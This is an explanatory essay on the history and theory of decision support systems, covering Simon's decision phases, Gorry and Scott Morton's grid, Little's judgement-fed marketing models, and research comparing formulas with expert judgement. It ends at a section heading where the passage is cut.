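# Decision Support Systems and Managerial Oversight of Automated Decisions

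## What decision support theory says about computers and managers

A decision support system (DSS) is an interactive computer system that supplies data, models or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. Researchers, chiefly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began studying these systems around 1970 to work out which parts of a decision a computer should take over and which should stay with a manager. Companies and governments now face the same question over retail prices, bank loans, welfare debts and AI agents, and they still rely on distinctions that the early researchers drew.

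Decision support theory grew out of disappointment with early business computing. Between 1955 and 1970, large firms bought computers and built what they called management information systems, most of which did routine data processing. In *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (1971), G. Anthony Gorry and Michael Scott Morton of MIT observed that very few of these systems had changed how managers made decisions. They attributed this to firms having no overview of their own decisions. Without one, a firm tended to assign its scarce programmers to the strongest manager or the latest crisis. To provide that overview, Gorry and Scott Morton combined Herbert Simon's account of how people solve problems with Robert Anthony's account of what managers do.

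### Simon's three phases

Simon, who worked at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and was among the founders of artificial intelligence research, placed decisions on a continuum in *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960). At one end are programmed decisions, which are repetitive and for which an organisation has worked out a definite procedure. At the other are nonprogrammed decisions, which are new, hard to pin down, or so important that they deserve individual treatment, and for these people have to rely on general intelligence. "Programmed" means that a procedure exists, whether or not a computer runs it. Gorry and Scott Morton changed the words to "structured" and "unstructured" because they wanted terms that described the problem without suggesting a machine.

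Simon also split every decision into phases. Intelligence, a word he borrowed from the military, is searching for conditions that call for a decision. Design is inventing and analysing possible courses of action, and choice is selecting one. The phases don't always run in order, because a manager halfway through design may discover that the problem is a different one and go back to intelligence, and each subproblem has its own phases.

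The field uses these phases to define its main terms exactly. In a structured decision, people can write down rules for finding the problem, generating the options and picking one. In a semi-structured decision, they can write rules for only one or two of these phases, and the rest needs judgement. In an unstructured decision, nobody can yet write rules for any of them, though that may change.

### Anthony's levels and the grid

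Anthony, of Harvard Business School, sorted managerial work by its purpose. Strategic planning means deciding on the organisation's objectives and on the resources and policies for reaching them. In management control, managers make sure that people use those resources effectively and efficiently. Operational control means making sure that specific tasks, such as manufacturing a particular part, are done properly.

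Each level needs different information. Strategic planners need broad, aggregated information, much of it about the future and from outside the firm. They need it infrequently, and rough figures are often enough. People in operational control constantly need narrow, detailed, accurate figures from inside the firm. Management control falls between the two, though managers get much of the information they need by talking to people. Gorry and Scott Morton used this contrast to argue against the then-fashionable "total systems approach", whose advocates wanted to build every system in a firm on one base of detailed operating data. They replied that a five-year sales forecast rarely needs the accounting records behind every invoice, because a sample or an estimate usually costs less and works as well.

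Crossing Anthony's levels with Simon's continuum produces a grid. The examples in it are Gorry and Scott Morton's own.

| Level | Largely structured | Largely unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| Operational control | Processing a customer's order; reordering high-volume parts | Controlling a project under way; scheduling jobs on machines |
| Management control | Analysing variances in engineered costs; short-term forecasting | Preparing a budget; planning sales and production |
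| Strategic planning | Choosing the mix of an oil company's tanker fleet; locating a factory | Mergers and acquisitions; planning new products |

How structured a decision is does not depend on the seniority of the manager who makes it. Choosing the mix of ships in a tanker fleet is a strategic decision worth a great deal of money, but the economics largely determine the answer, and a simulation model can find it. Assigning the afternoon's jobs to machines is a low-level decision, yet in 1971 no good automatic method existed for it. A firm therefore cannot decide which decisions to automate by their level in the organisation.

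Almost all the computing effort of the 1960s had gone into structured operational control, while the decisions that occupied senior managers were unstructured. Gorry and Scott Morton thought interactive terminals had the greatest potential for semi-structured decisions, where a program could handle the phases that had rules and a person could handle the rest.

Gorry and Scott Morton argued that systems designers used to structured problems tended to blame poor decisions on poor information, and so supplied more of it. In their view, most managers already had more data than they could use but lacked a good way of thinking about it. Many predicted the future with simple, static models of the past. A support system should therefore help a manager process information and understand how decisions connect to goals. Building one starts with getting managers to describe how they see their business,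 a skill that technically strong computer departments often did not have.

*An experimental validation of the Gorry and Scott Morton framework* (1989) reports a laboratory test of the grid with MBA students. The level of the information attributes varied across types of system in the direction the framework predicts. But the students' ability to tell the attributes apart depended partly on how the experimenters presented the material and partly on field dependency, the degree to which a thing's surroundings affect how someone perceives it. The study offers decent support for the framework's claims about information but leaves open whether firms that plan with the grid make better decisions.

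### A structured decision, and what unsettles it

Gorry and Scott Morton's example of a fully structured decision is the reordering of stock in a simple case, where the firm knows demand, delivery times and costs with fair accuracy. The standard tool is the economic order quantity formula, which balances two costs. Each order carries a fixed cost, K, so a firm that orders in large batches pays it less often. Each unit in the warehouse costs h a year to hold, so large batches also mean more money tied up in stock. If yearly demand is D and the batch size is Q, the firm places D/Q orders a year and holds Q/2 units on average. Its yearly cost is

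KD/Q + hQ/2

and this total is lowest where the two parts are equal, which gives

Q = √(2DK/h)

If demand is 1,000 units a year, each order costs $50 and holding a unit for a year costs $4, then Q = √(2 × 1,000 × 50 / 4) = √25,000, or about 158 units. The firm orders roughly every 58 days and spends about $316 a year each on ordering and holding.

All three of Simon's phases have rules here. The intelligence phase uses a reorder point. If the supplier takes two weeks to deliver, the firm sells about 38 units in that time, so a program raises an order when stock falls to 38. The design phase uses the formula. Choice is trivial because the formula gives only one answer, and the order can go out without anyone looking at it.

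Now suppose a sales representative hears that a customer who buys 600 of those 1,000 units may be about to leave. The rumour doesn't change the program's inputs. Stock is still above 38, so the reorder rule does not trigger, and the demand estimate, based on last year's sales, is still 1,000. Someone has to notice that the rumour matters to the stockroom, judge how likely it is to be true, and decide whether there is a problem today even though no threshold has been crossed. This makes the intelligence phase unstructured and the decision as a whole semi-structured.

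The formula is still useful. If the manager concludes that the customer is gone, demand falls to 400 and the formula gives a best batch of exactly 100. Gorry and Scott Morton describe this division of work for semi-structured problems in which finding the problem is the difficult part. A person searches for the problem with help from a flexible system, and the computer does the design and the choice.

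The manager can contribute more by considering options outside the formula than by correcting the order size. Had the firm kept ordering 158 units at the lower demand, its yearly cost would have been about $443 instead of a possible $400. The difference is only 11% of a small sum because total cost is not very sensitive to batch size. But the manager could also telephone the customer, offer a better price, or order 80 units, about a month's supply at the old rate, and wait for news. Once such options are considered, the design phase is no longer structured either.

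### The moving line

Gorry and Scott Morton thought the boundary between structured and unstructured decisions could move. As people come to understand a decision better, they can write rules for more of it, so it becomes more structured. They cited reordering as proof. Not long before, they wrote, a well-paid middle manager had made that decision in most organisations, and the manager's skill had visibly affected profit. By 1971, the formula did better on average than most people for standard items. They expected work on decision support to speed up this shift, because building a support system forces analysts to study how people make a decision.

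*Some Perspectives on Computerized Management Decision Making Systems* (Scott Morton, 1978) reports that programs were also running refineries, balancing production lines, deciding whether to extend credit to a customer and, in the US military, assigning people to posts. Managers and supervisors had once made the line-balancing decisions themselves.

In the same paper, Scott Morton used chess as an example of a problem that was still effectively unstructured, since no program of the time could seriously challenge a good player. He proposed a support system in which the computer would supply openings from a database of great moves and play the endgame by exhaustive search. In the middle game it would only point out obvious moves and pitfalls, and the human would decide. This division of labour was sensible for 1978, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and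 programs now outplay every human in the middle game too.

Chess crossed the line in large part because computers could search far more positions, and not, as the theory had it, because grandmasters managed to write down their judgement as rules. Simon (1973) had already explained why this could happen. He argued in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* that no real boundary separates well structured problems from ill structured ones, because structure depends on both the problem and the power of whoever is solving it. The best move in chess is well defined in principle, but for a player or program that cannot compute it, chess is an ill structured problem and remains one until a stronger solver comes along. Simon saw no reason why artificial intelligence could not handle problems that people call ill structured, such as designing a house.

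If Simon was right, a decision is "unstructured" only relative to the methods available at the time, which is a weak reason to reserve it for people permanently. Gorry and Scott Morton held that analysts must model a decision process before they can design a system for it, so automation would always follow understanding. They did not foresee that machine learning would loosen that connection. Power, Heavin and Keenan (2019), in *Decision Systems Redux*, describe how a program can derive decision rules from past records, such as rules about which customers should get a discount, without an expert's laborious help. An organization can then automate a decision even though the managers responsible for it understand it no better than before. It may be impossible to check a rule that a program has extracted from a million transactions term by term, as anyone can do with the reorder formula.

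### Will there always be problems left for managers?

Gorry and Scott Morton argued that the movement of the line does not imply replacing managers, because the set of problems is infinite and every solved problem leaves ten more to attend to.

This argument is better than it may sound. The firms that decision support theorists knew had many more decisions worth improving than their managers had time for, and a manager who no longer worked out order quantities could think about pricing or new products. Solving one problem can also create new decisions. A company that can restock automatically can carry more items in more warehouses, and someone has to decide which items to carry and where. There is also some historical evidence for the argument. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, draws on Shoshana Zuboff's research of the 1980s, which found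 that firms had repeatedly moved the most routine parts of executive work into new, lower-level jobs, while the higher positions survived and kept the discretionary work.

Yet an endless supply of problems guarantees work only for whoever solves them best or most cheaply, so the argument must also assume that this will be people. Simon himself predicted in 1960 that, well within twenty-five years, machines would have the technical capability to perform any human function in an organisation. He was badly wrong about the date, but the argument would still fail if machines became able to take up new problems as fast as old ones are solved. Some AI agents are a step in that direction because they frame the options themselves, which is part of the work that the theory left to people.

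Simon's second defence, which Langlois develops at length, rests on comparative advantage, the economic principle that work should go to whoever is relatively better at it, even if someone else is better at everything. In Simon's example, computers match executives in quality but are a hundred times faster at investment decisions and only ten times faster at handling employee grievances, so the computers should make the investments and the executives should handle the grievances. A RAND Corporation paper, *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), had made the related point that once programmers have solved the technical problems, the choice between person and computer depends less on feasibility and more on costs and other consequences.

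The principle implies that people will keep some task, but not that they will keep their pay, and it applies only while computer time is scarce. Adding prices to Simon's example shows this. If an executive settles one grievance an hour, a computer settles ten, and computer time costs $20 an hour, then the computer settles each grievance for $2, and no firm would pay the executive more than $2 an hour for the same work. The executive is in a much better position if computer time is scarce and investment decisions take all of it. Langlois expected people to keep the work that calls for flexibility because building narrow machines would continue to make economic sense. That was a fair reading of the technology in 2002, but it relies on an assumption about costs, which change over time.

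The argument has two smaller gaps. First, the middle manager who was good at reordering may not be the person a firm wants for planning acquisitions, so particular managers may lose their jobs even if managers as a class are safe. Second, the argument covers only employment, not who monitors a decision after it has been automated. An automatic reorder program will keep buying 158 units at a time after the large customer has left, and if the manager who used to know that customer is now busy with one of the ten other problems, it may be months before anyone notices.

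### Support and automation

The role an organisation gives a computer is a separate matter from which decisions the computer can make. An automated decision system's output takes effect without a person deciding the individual case, whereas a DSS leaves the decision to a person. Scott Morton called the difference between decision making and decision support "a key concept", and the history by Power and colleagues is largely about how the two became separate.

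In the early 1960s, writers treated decision support and automation together, using "decision system" for the whole arrangement of people, procedures and machines through which a firm reached its decisions. J. C. R. Licklider, a pioneer of interactive computing, imagined in 1960 a partnership in which computers would do the statistical evaluation and people would handle very improbable situations when they arose. Time-sharing then let many users work at terminals on one computer, so researchers could give managers direct use of a model. According to Power and colleagues, the phrase "decision support system" first appeared in the version of Gorry and Scott Morton's paper that *Sloan Management Review* published in 1971 (the working paper from earlier that year has "management decision systems"). From the early 1970s, academics concentrated almost entirely on support, including John Little's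 rules for models that managers would be willing to use, while automation continued in pricing, lending and share trading.

Scott Morton found that the problems firms had successfully automated had several things in common. Their phases, data and rules were all known in advance, the environment was predictable or, if not, there was no time pressure, and the decision did not require managers or departments to talk to each other. Decision support suited problems where a program could not do the whole job but managers did it poorly by intuition alone.

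He also noticed that a system that replaces a person must be complete, because whatever its designers forgot will go wrong. A support system can have gaps, since the manager is still there and can overrule it. This saves the designers work, but the manager then has to catch the mistakes, and needs the time, knowledge and authority to do it.

Many arrangements fall between the two. A human is "in the loop" when a person approves each decision, and "on the loop" when a person watches the system and steps in on exceptions. Power and colleagues expect that even largely automated systems will always produce exceptions, and they describe a system that is 95% automated, with people directing the more complex cases. The cases left to people are unlikely to be a random sample. Langlois distinguishes variation within a known set of possibilities, such as a customer ordering a different size, which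 machines manage well, from variation that nobody anticipated, such as the rumour about the large customer. The person on the loop therefore tends to get the cases that are hardest to understand, often at short notice. Power and colleagues cite two extreme examples of a failed handover, the crash of Air France flight 447 into the Atlantic in 2009 and the crash of an Uber automated car. In their account, the automation handed control back to people who could not quickly work out what to do.

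### Terms for who decides

Later research added terms for how systems and their users interact. In an override, a person replaces the system's recommendation or default with another decision, as when the manager changes 158 units to 100. Adherence is the share of a system's recommendations that its users follow. Private information is relevant information that the manager has and the model lacks, such as the rumour about the customer. A decision right is the authority to make a given decision, including the authority to override. Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use a model's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

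Whether a buyer shows algorithm aversion or automation bias depends on how good the advice is, though people often use the terms as if it did not. Ignoring a bad forecast is not algorithm aversion, and accepting a sound order after checking it properly is not automation bias. The adherence rate alone is therefore weak evidence of either. If a buyer follows 190 of 200 order recommendations in a quarter, that 95% adherence is what one would expect from either an attentive buyer with an excellent formula or one who stopped reading the recommendations in the second week. Telling these buyers apart requires knowing what the ten overrides cost or saved and how many of the 190 accepted orders a careful person would have changed.

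## The first decision support systems and Little's rules for managers' models

Scott Morton built and tested a decision support system before the field had a name. In 1966 and 1967, while a doctoral student at Harvard Business School, he studied managers at Westinghouse, an American electrical manufacturer, as they planned production using a computer display. *The Impact of Interactive Visual Display Systems on the Management Planning Process* (Scott Morton and Stephens, 1968) describes the system and its effects.

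### Planning production on a screen

The users were the marketing and production managers of Westinghouse's laundry equipment division. Together they had to settle a sales plan and a production plan for the coming months, covering every model in each of its colours and balancing expected demand, merchandising plans, existing stock and factory capacity. Plans that looked right for each model could still add up to too much stock or an underused factory, so the managers had to check the totals as well as the individual plans.

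The computer supplied past sales, earlier production schedules, stock levels and a forecast as a first approximation. The marketing manager judged how promotions and competitors would change that forecast, and the production manager knew the state of the factory and its workforce. They used a light pen on a 21-inch screen connected by telephone line to two Univac mainframes, and a complicated graph took about ten seconds to appear. The data were at least a week old, which did not matter because the managers were planning months ahead, but a slow reply would have interrupted their thinking.

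Scott Morton studied the decision process before and after the system arrived. His book on the project, *Management Decision Systems* (1971), divides each of Simon's three phases into generating, manipulating and selecting, and compares the old and new processes in each of the nine resulting cells. The 1968 paper reports changes in every phase. In the intelligence phase, the managers could browse the data for trouble and found more problems than before. Graphs helped in the design phase by making trends and deviations obvious. In the choice phase, the managers tried several solutions in turn and saw the consequences of each, so they spent much less time arguing about what a plan would probably do. They also seemed to have less need for a staff analyst to mediate between them and interpret the figures.

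Some of this went beyond what the designers had intended. One of their aims was software that would not hinder a manager's natural way of solving problems, but the quick replies led managers to solve them differently. They examined many alternatives at the terminal, where hand calculation had allowed only a few. As they got used to its simple models, they asked for more complex ones and, where possible, for optimisation. Scott Morton and Stephens attributed the success of this first application more to luck than to deliberate design.

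The study is good evidence that the system changed how these managers worked, but much weaker evidence that it improved their plans. It followed one group of managers without a comparison group, the researcher had helped to create the system, and the 1968 paper gives no figures for time saved or profit gained. Managers who look at more alternatives may well choose better, but confirming this would require measuring the results.

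Thomas Gerrity, at MIT, applied the same idea to investment. Power and colleagues describe a system he designed to help investment managers administer their clients' share portfolios day to day. In his 1970 doctoral thesis, Gerrity defined a "man-machine decision system" as three interacting components: the decision maker, the computer and its associated technology, and the decision task, including the information available for it. By this definition the manager is part of the system, so the same program might work well for one manager and badly for another, and testing the software alone could not establish its value.

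### Why managers did not use models

These were prototypes, and most management science had not reached managers at all. John D. C. Little, an operations researcher at MIT who had spent the 1960s building marketing models with large companies, complained about this in a working paper that became one of the most cited articles in the field. He wrote at the start of the published version, *Models and Managers* (1970), that managers "practically never" used management science models. In *Comments on "Models and Managers"* (2004), Little called it a protest paper. Younger researchers had turned to mathematical theory, and the share of journal articles that described a working application had fallen.

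Little named four obstacles. Good models were hard to find, since many published ones left out the variables managers could change. Putting reliable numbers into a model was even harder, because it took data and skilled people. Managers did not understand the models, and most models were incomplete on important points.

Little (1969) explains in the working paper *Models and managers* that the last two obstacles made each other worse. A manager who was responsible for the results was reluctant to trust assumptions hidden in jargon, but lacked the training to examine the model in detail. The easy response was to find an omission and delay using the model. The researcher then added the missing factor, which made the model even harder to understand. Meanwhile, the manager kept using an intuitive model far simpler than the rejected one.

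Little did not think managers should simply do what a model recommended. An analyst at an oil refinery, who regularly ran mathematical programs to plan production, told him that the plant manager never implemented the results but would not have wanted the runs to stop. The manager would study a set of results, think about it and ask for more, until he finally had the courage to decide. Little had seen users of his own media-planning model, MEDIAC, behave similarly. When its schedule contradicted their intuition, they traced the difference to particular inputs, then either changed an input or accepted that they had learned something. Little compared the computer to a subordinate who has to explain a recommendation to the boss.

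An adherence rate would misrepresent this kind of use, because the refinery manager followed none of the recommendations exactly, but they may have influenced every decision he made.

### Six requirements

Little proposed a type of model he called a decision calculus, a set of procedures for processing data and judgements to help a manager decide. He set six requirements for it.

| Requirement | What it means | Reason |
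|---|---|---|
| Simple | Easy to understand, with unimportant detail left out | People reject what they do not understand |
| Robust | Hard to get absurd answers from | The model's structure should keep its answers within sensible limits |
| Easy to control | The user knows which inputs would produce a given output | Managers may avoid a model that they fear will force them into actions they do not believe in |
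| Adaptive | The user can adjust it as information arrives | Conditions change, and forecasts turn out wrong |
| Complete on important issues | It includes important effects even if someone has to estimate them by judgement | Leaving out an important effect can make the "best" answer absurd |
| Easy to communicate with | The user can change inputs quickly, in familiar terms, and understand the results | People come to understand a problem by trying one thing after another |

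Some managers told Little that a decision they made once a year hardly needed an answer in ten seconds. He replied that few people decide after the first run of the model, so the important delay is the user's wait before taking the next step in thinking about the problem, not the time left until the decision is due.

The third requirement is the most open to abuse. A manager who knows which inputs will produce any desired output can pick the answer first and then supply the inputs to justify it. Little conceded that this sounded bad, but argued that most managers would try to be accurate where they could, and that otherwise the model should represent the business as the manager saw it. He didn't expect much abuse because managers who turned to a model really wanted help. This is plausible for a manager working alone on a budget, but less so for one who has to persuade a finance director to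 approve it.

Simplicity and completeness are also in tension. Little relied on judgement to reconcile them, holding that a manager should estimate an important effect nobody had measured instead of leaving it out.

### An advertising budget built from four judgements

Little's example was ADBUDG, a program for product managers who set advertising budgets. The manager gives four figures for a brand's market share: the share at current spending, the share if advertising stopped for one period, the share if advertising rose to saturation, and the share if it rose by half. The program then draws a smooth curve through them:

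share = min + (max − min) × a^g / (d + a^g)

Here a is advertising as a multiple of current spending, min and max are the shares at zero advertising and at saturation, and d and g are constants the program calculates. The manager never has to think about d or g, in keeping with Little's rule that a program should take inputs in the user's own terms.

Suppose a manager puts the minimum at 20%, the maximum at 60%, the share at current spending at 40%, and the share with half as much advertising again at 48%. At current spending, a = 1, so a^g is also 1 whatever g may be, and the formula becomes

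40 = 20 + 40 / (d + 1)

which gives d = 1. At 1.5 times current spending,

48 = 20 + 40 × 1.5^g / (1 + 1.5^g)

The fraction must equal 0.7, so 1.5^g = 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, and g = ln 2.33 / ln 1.5, or about 2.1. When g is above 1, the curve is S-shaped, so the first dollars of advertising achieve little, the next achieve more, and returns then diminish. When g is 1 or less, returns diminish from the start.

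The same calculation reproduces the example in Little's paper, which uses Groovy, a made-up molasses brand. Its four shares are 1.77%, 2.25%, 1.86% and 1.95%, which give d = 4.333 and g = 2.357, the constants his program printed.

The curve is sensitive to each judgement. If the first manager had expected the extra advertising to produce a share of 44% instead of 48%, g would be exactly 1 and the curve would have a different shape.

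| Advertising (current = 1) | Share if the manager expects 48% at 1.5 | Share if the manager expects 44% at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 27.6% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 48% | 44% |
| 2 | 52.4% | 46.7% |

Suppose the brand spends $12 million on advertising and each point of share brings in $1 million before advertising costs. Raising that spending by 50% would cost $6 million. By the more optimistic manager's estimate, the brand would gain eight points and make $2 million from the increase, while by the other's it would gain four points and lose $2 million. The formula reduces their disagreement about the budget to one number, the share gained from the extra spending, which the firm could test by spending more in a few regions.

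The formula also shows what Little meant by robustness. A straight line through the optimistic manager's 40% and 48% would predict a share of 104% at five times current spending. An optimising program using that line would recommend spending without limit, because every extra dollar earns more than a dollar. On Little's curve, the share at five times current spending is just under 59%, and it can never exceed the manager's stated maximum of 60%.

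A fuller version, ADBUDG II, covered several periods and let part of each gain in share carry over into the next. Managers could also enter their estimates of other influences on share. In one example, a promotion that raises share by 10%, new packaging that raises it by 5% and competitors' actions that lower it by 2% together multiply the brand's share by 1.132. The program then calculated profit and reported whether an extra advertising dollar in each quarter would pay for itself.

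For Groovy, an extra dollar of advertising in the first quarter would add $1.63 to the year's profit, while one in the fourth quarter would lose 38 cents. The fourth-quarter figure leaves out profit after December, although by the program's own figures about 95% of a gain in share survives into the following quarter. Counting one more quarter would turn the loss into a profit. A manager who took the loss at face value would cut advertising at the end of the year. Users can notice this problem if they understand how the model calculates profit, but probably not if they see only the recommendation.

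### A product manager's quarterly review

Three product managers at two companies tried the model. One of them and a colleague used it for a quarterly review of a brand's annual plan. They first adjusted the inputs until the model reproduced the plan, so that it represented the manager's beliefs at the start of the year. In the first quarter, both sales and advertising spending had fallen below plan. When they entered the actual spending, the model accounted for only part of the sales shortfall.

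The rest could mean that advertising was more powerful than the manager had assumed, or that something else had gone wrong, and the data were not enough to tell which. The manager thought other factors were responsible and saw no reason they would go away, so the pair lowered the non-advertising index for the whole year and got a poor forecast. They then used the model to test changes already under discussion, including a new price, new packaging and a later promotion. The results suggested moving some advertising money between quarters, which the company did.

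Here a person's judgement entered the model as a parameter and then affected every later forecast. Because the assumption was written down, a colleague could challenge it. But a manager can always explain a disappointing quarter by adjusting an index, and the model will then fit the past perfectly. Little knew that his models had more parameters than the data could determine, so he wanted users to judge the models by their forecasts and to look for the reason whenever a forecast was wrong.

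Of the other two managers, one came to understand the model very well and suggested improvements. Little's team helped the third in a rush during a budget problem. The results affected his recommendations, but Little did not think the manager had made the model his own.

### Do judgement-fed models improve decisions?

Researchers tested Little's reliance on judgement more than any of his other guidelines, because it is easy to doubt. A program that turns a manager's poor intuition into a precise budget may make the error look scientific without correcting it.

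The best field evidence in its favour comes from airline sales. Fudge and Lodish (1977), in *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of a Model Based Salesman's Planning System*, studied twenty United Airlines salesmen in New York and San Francisco. Local managers matched them in ten pairs by personal characteristics, territory, revenue and mix of accounts, and one randomly chosen member of each pair used a program named CALLPLAN. The salesman and his manager estimated how much each account would buy at different numbers of visits. The program combined these estimates with travel time, visit length and account profitability to find the visit schedule that would maximise sales or profit in the time available.

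After six months, the CALLPLAN users had on average 8.1% higher sales than their counterparts. Fudge and Lodish estimated that an increase this large had less than a 2.5% probability of occurring by chance, or about 4% counting differences in either direction. The control group knew about the experiment and also estimated its future sales by hand, so the effort of making forecasts is unlikely to explain the whole gap. However, there were only ten pairs, and Lodish had invented the program he was testing. The users were sceptical at first but accepted the model once they realised that they controlled it, much as Little would have predicted.

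Little also cites an earlier field experiment, which Franz Edelman published in 1965 in an article on competitive bidding. Edelman too compared a test group with a control group and reported better decisions with a model that included judgemental estimates.

Laboratory results were mixed. McIntyre (1982), in *An Experimental Study of the Impact of Judgment-Based Marketing Models*, had 96 people allocate effort across a market. He varied the number of units they divided it among and the amount of random noise in the market, and accounted for differences in mathematical ability and thinking style. The judgment-based model generally improved decisions on a broad range of measures, especially profit.

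Chakravarti, Mitchell and Staelin (1979) tested ADBUDG in *Judgment Based Marketing Decision Models*. They found that managers who had experienced only one part of a curved response could not accurately predict results or estimate the model's parameters for the unfamiliar parts. In some situations, using the model led to worse decisions. Little later summarized their two sets of experiments as showing that people with the model did worse on average.

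In the advertising example, a second manager might agree with the first about the 20% minimum and the 40% current share, but put the maximum at 50% instead of 60%. With d = 0.5 and g of about 3.1, the second manager's curve stays within half a percentage point of the first between 80% and 120% of current spending. If the brand's spending has never left that range, there is almost no way to tell from its sales which manager is right. Yet at double the current spending, the first curve gives a share of 52% and the second 48%. ADBUDG requires the figures that experience is least likely to supply, such as the share at saturation, and an optimising program may then set the budget in that part of the curve.

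In a commentary, Little and Lodish (1981) agreed with many of the conclusions but doubted that the experiments could show decision calculus models to be harmful. The participants had to estimate five parameters from six to eighteen observations of advertising and market share, with no other information about the market. Little and Lodish argued that real managers draw on several sources and know their customers in detail.

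This is a fair criticism of the laboratory task, but it only partly answers the finding. Knowing one's customers helps a manager predict how they would respond to a modest change. It less clearly helps a manager predict what would happen if advertising stopped or tripled, when nobody at the firm has seen either. The two favourable field experiments did not test the advertising model either. An airline salesman who visits some accounts weekly and others twice a year has seen a range of call frequencies, so his estimates are probably better founded than a product manager's guess about saturation. Together, the studies support using people's judgements as model inputs where those people have varied experience of what they are estimating, and give good reason for caution where the model extrapolates beyond that experience.

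Later research offers one reason models can help even experienced people. *Improving Decision Making by Means of a Marketing Decision Support System* (1998) reports an experiment in which such a system made marketing decisions more effective. The system helped users identify the variables that mattered and made them less likely to start from a convenient figure and adjust it too little.

Little regarded judgement as a stopgap. Feinberg, Hauser and colleagues (2025), in *The Legacy of John Little for Marketing Science*, recall that he wanted to replace it with hard data as soon as such data existed, and that he was delighted when supermarket checkout scanners began to supply them. Interest in testing judgemental inputs faded as the data improved.

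### Fisher's two modes

More data brought a different problem, because managers often did not know when a figure came from a model. By 2004, firms that sold supermarket data were using built-in models to calculate figures such as how strongly shoppers respond to a price cut, and managers often called the results "data". Little still wanted models to seem simple to their users, but he accepted that experts would have to show elsewhere that the underlying methods were valid. He had expected more of simplicity in 1970, when it was meant to let managers see for themselves why a model gave the answer it did.

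While writing his 2004 commentary, Little exchanged emails with Marshall Fisher, a researcher who had built working models for logistics and scheduling. Fisher had concluded that firms can use a model in two ways. They can run it fully automatically, as with his models that planned delivery routes overnight or set reorder points for millions of combinations of shop and product. This requires a very accurate model and powerful optimisation, but after a period of validation the model can run as a black box. Firms can also use a model to support a manager who directs it. For this use, Fisher found that simplicity and transparency beat complex optimisation "every time", because a closely involved manager could work with the model.

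Most of his own failures had come from mixing the two by giving managers a sophisticated black box as a decision aid. The managers were responsible for the results and would not carry out recommendations they did not understand. This is one practitioner's experience, without a count of successes and failures, but it fits the reasons Little gave in 1970 for why managers refused to use models.

Fisher added that a firm can sometimes move from the second mode to the first. After working with a simple, transparent system, a manager may tire of looking after it and form a more precise idea of what it should do. Automated optimisation then becomes possible. The Westinghouse managers had begun this move in the 1960s, when familiarity with simple models led them to ask for optimising ones.

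## Sales forecasts: combining a model with a manager's judgement

John Little wanted managers to put their judgement into models. But by 1970, psychologists had spent more than a decade collecting evidence that experts who predict by judgement rarely beat a simple formula and often do worse. If the same is true of sales, a firm that lets managers change a model's forecasts can expect those forecasts to become less accurate.

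### Formulas against experts

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting an outcome from the same facts about a person, such as test scores and a life history. An expert weighs the facts informally, while a formula combines them in the same way every time. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) and found that the formula was almost always as good as the expert or better.

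Many of these results were close to ties. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%, and in the rest the difference was small. But a formula usually costs much less to run than an expert, which is a reason to prefer it even when the two are equally accurate.

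Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compares two ways of predicting how faculty in the University of Oregon's psychology department would rate graduate students some years after admission. The admissions committee's original scores had a correlation of only 0.19 with the later ratings, while a formula based on an entrance exam, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college had a correlation of 0.38. The committee's figure is rough because only 23 of the 111 students had scores on a comparable scale.

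Dawes thought that experts were good at choosing which facts mattered but bad at combining them. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and then rated the overall severity of each case. The ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients survived, but a regression on the doctors' codes did predict survival.

In these comparisons, the expert and the formula had the same recorded facts. Managers often also have private information, such as the rumour about the large customer, which the comparisons exclude by design. The comparisons are therefore good evidence that managers should not combine the figures in a database by intuition, but much weaker evidence about whether managers know something useful that the database lacks.

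### A formula that copies the judge

A formula can predict better than an expert even if it is never fitted to real outcomes. In judgmental bootstrapping, researchers fit a regression that predicts an expert's past judgements from the facts the expert had, then use it in the expert's place. The regression repeats any systematic mistakes the expert makes, yet it predicted better than the experts in all five data sets that Dawes summarises. The figures below are average correlations with the true outcome.

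| Prediction | Judges | Copy of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, by psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings, by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

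The usual explanation is that the regression is more consistent than the judge. A judgement is partly a rule applied to the facts and partly a remainder that changes from case to case, perhaps with the judge's mood. The regression keeps the rule and drops the remainder. Suppose a judge's predictions correlate 0.40 with the outcome and 0.80 with the judge's rule. If the remainder is pure noise, the rule alone will correlate 0.40/0.80, or 0.50, with the outcome.

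Dawes and a colleague built ten thousand formulas for each data set, choosing the weights at random and fixing only whether each fact should count for or against. On average these did about as well as the copies of the judges, and equal weights did better than either. This makes it doubtful that the copies distil the judges' expertise. The judges' useful contribution was mostly knowing which facts to look at and whether each counted for or against.

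Dawes knew of one published exception, a study in which 43 bank loan officers looked at five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and judged which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74% of the time, and the models copying their judgements were right 72% of the time. Another researcher then rescaled the ratios, some of which had very lopsided distributions, and found that 72% of the models now beat the officers they copied. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

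### An automated salesperson

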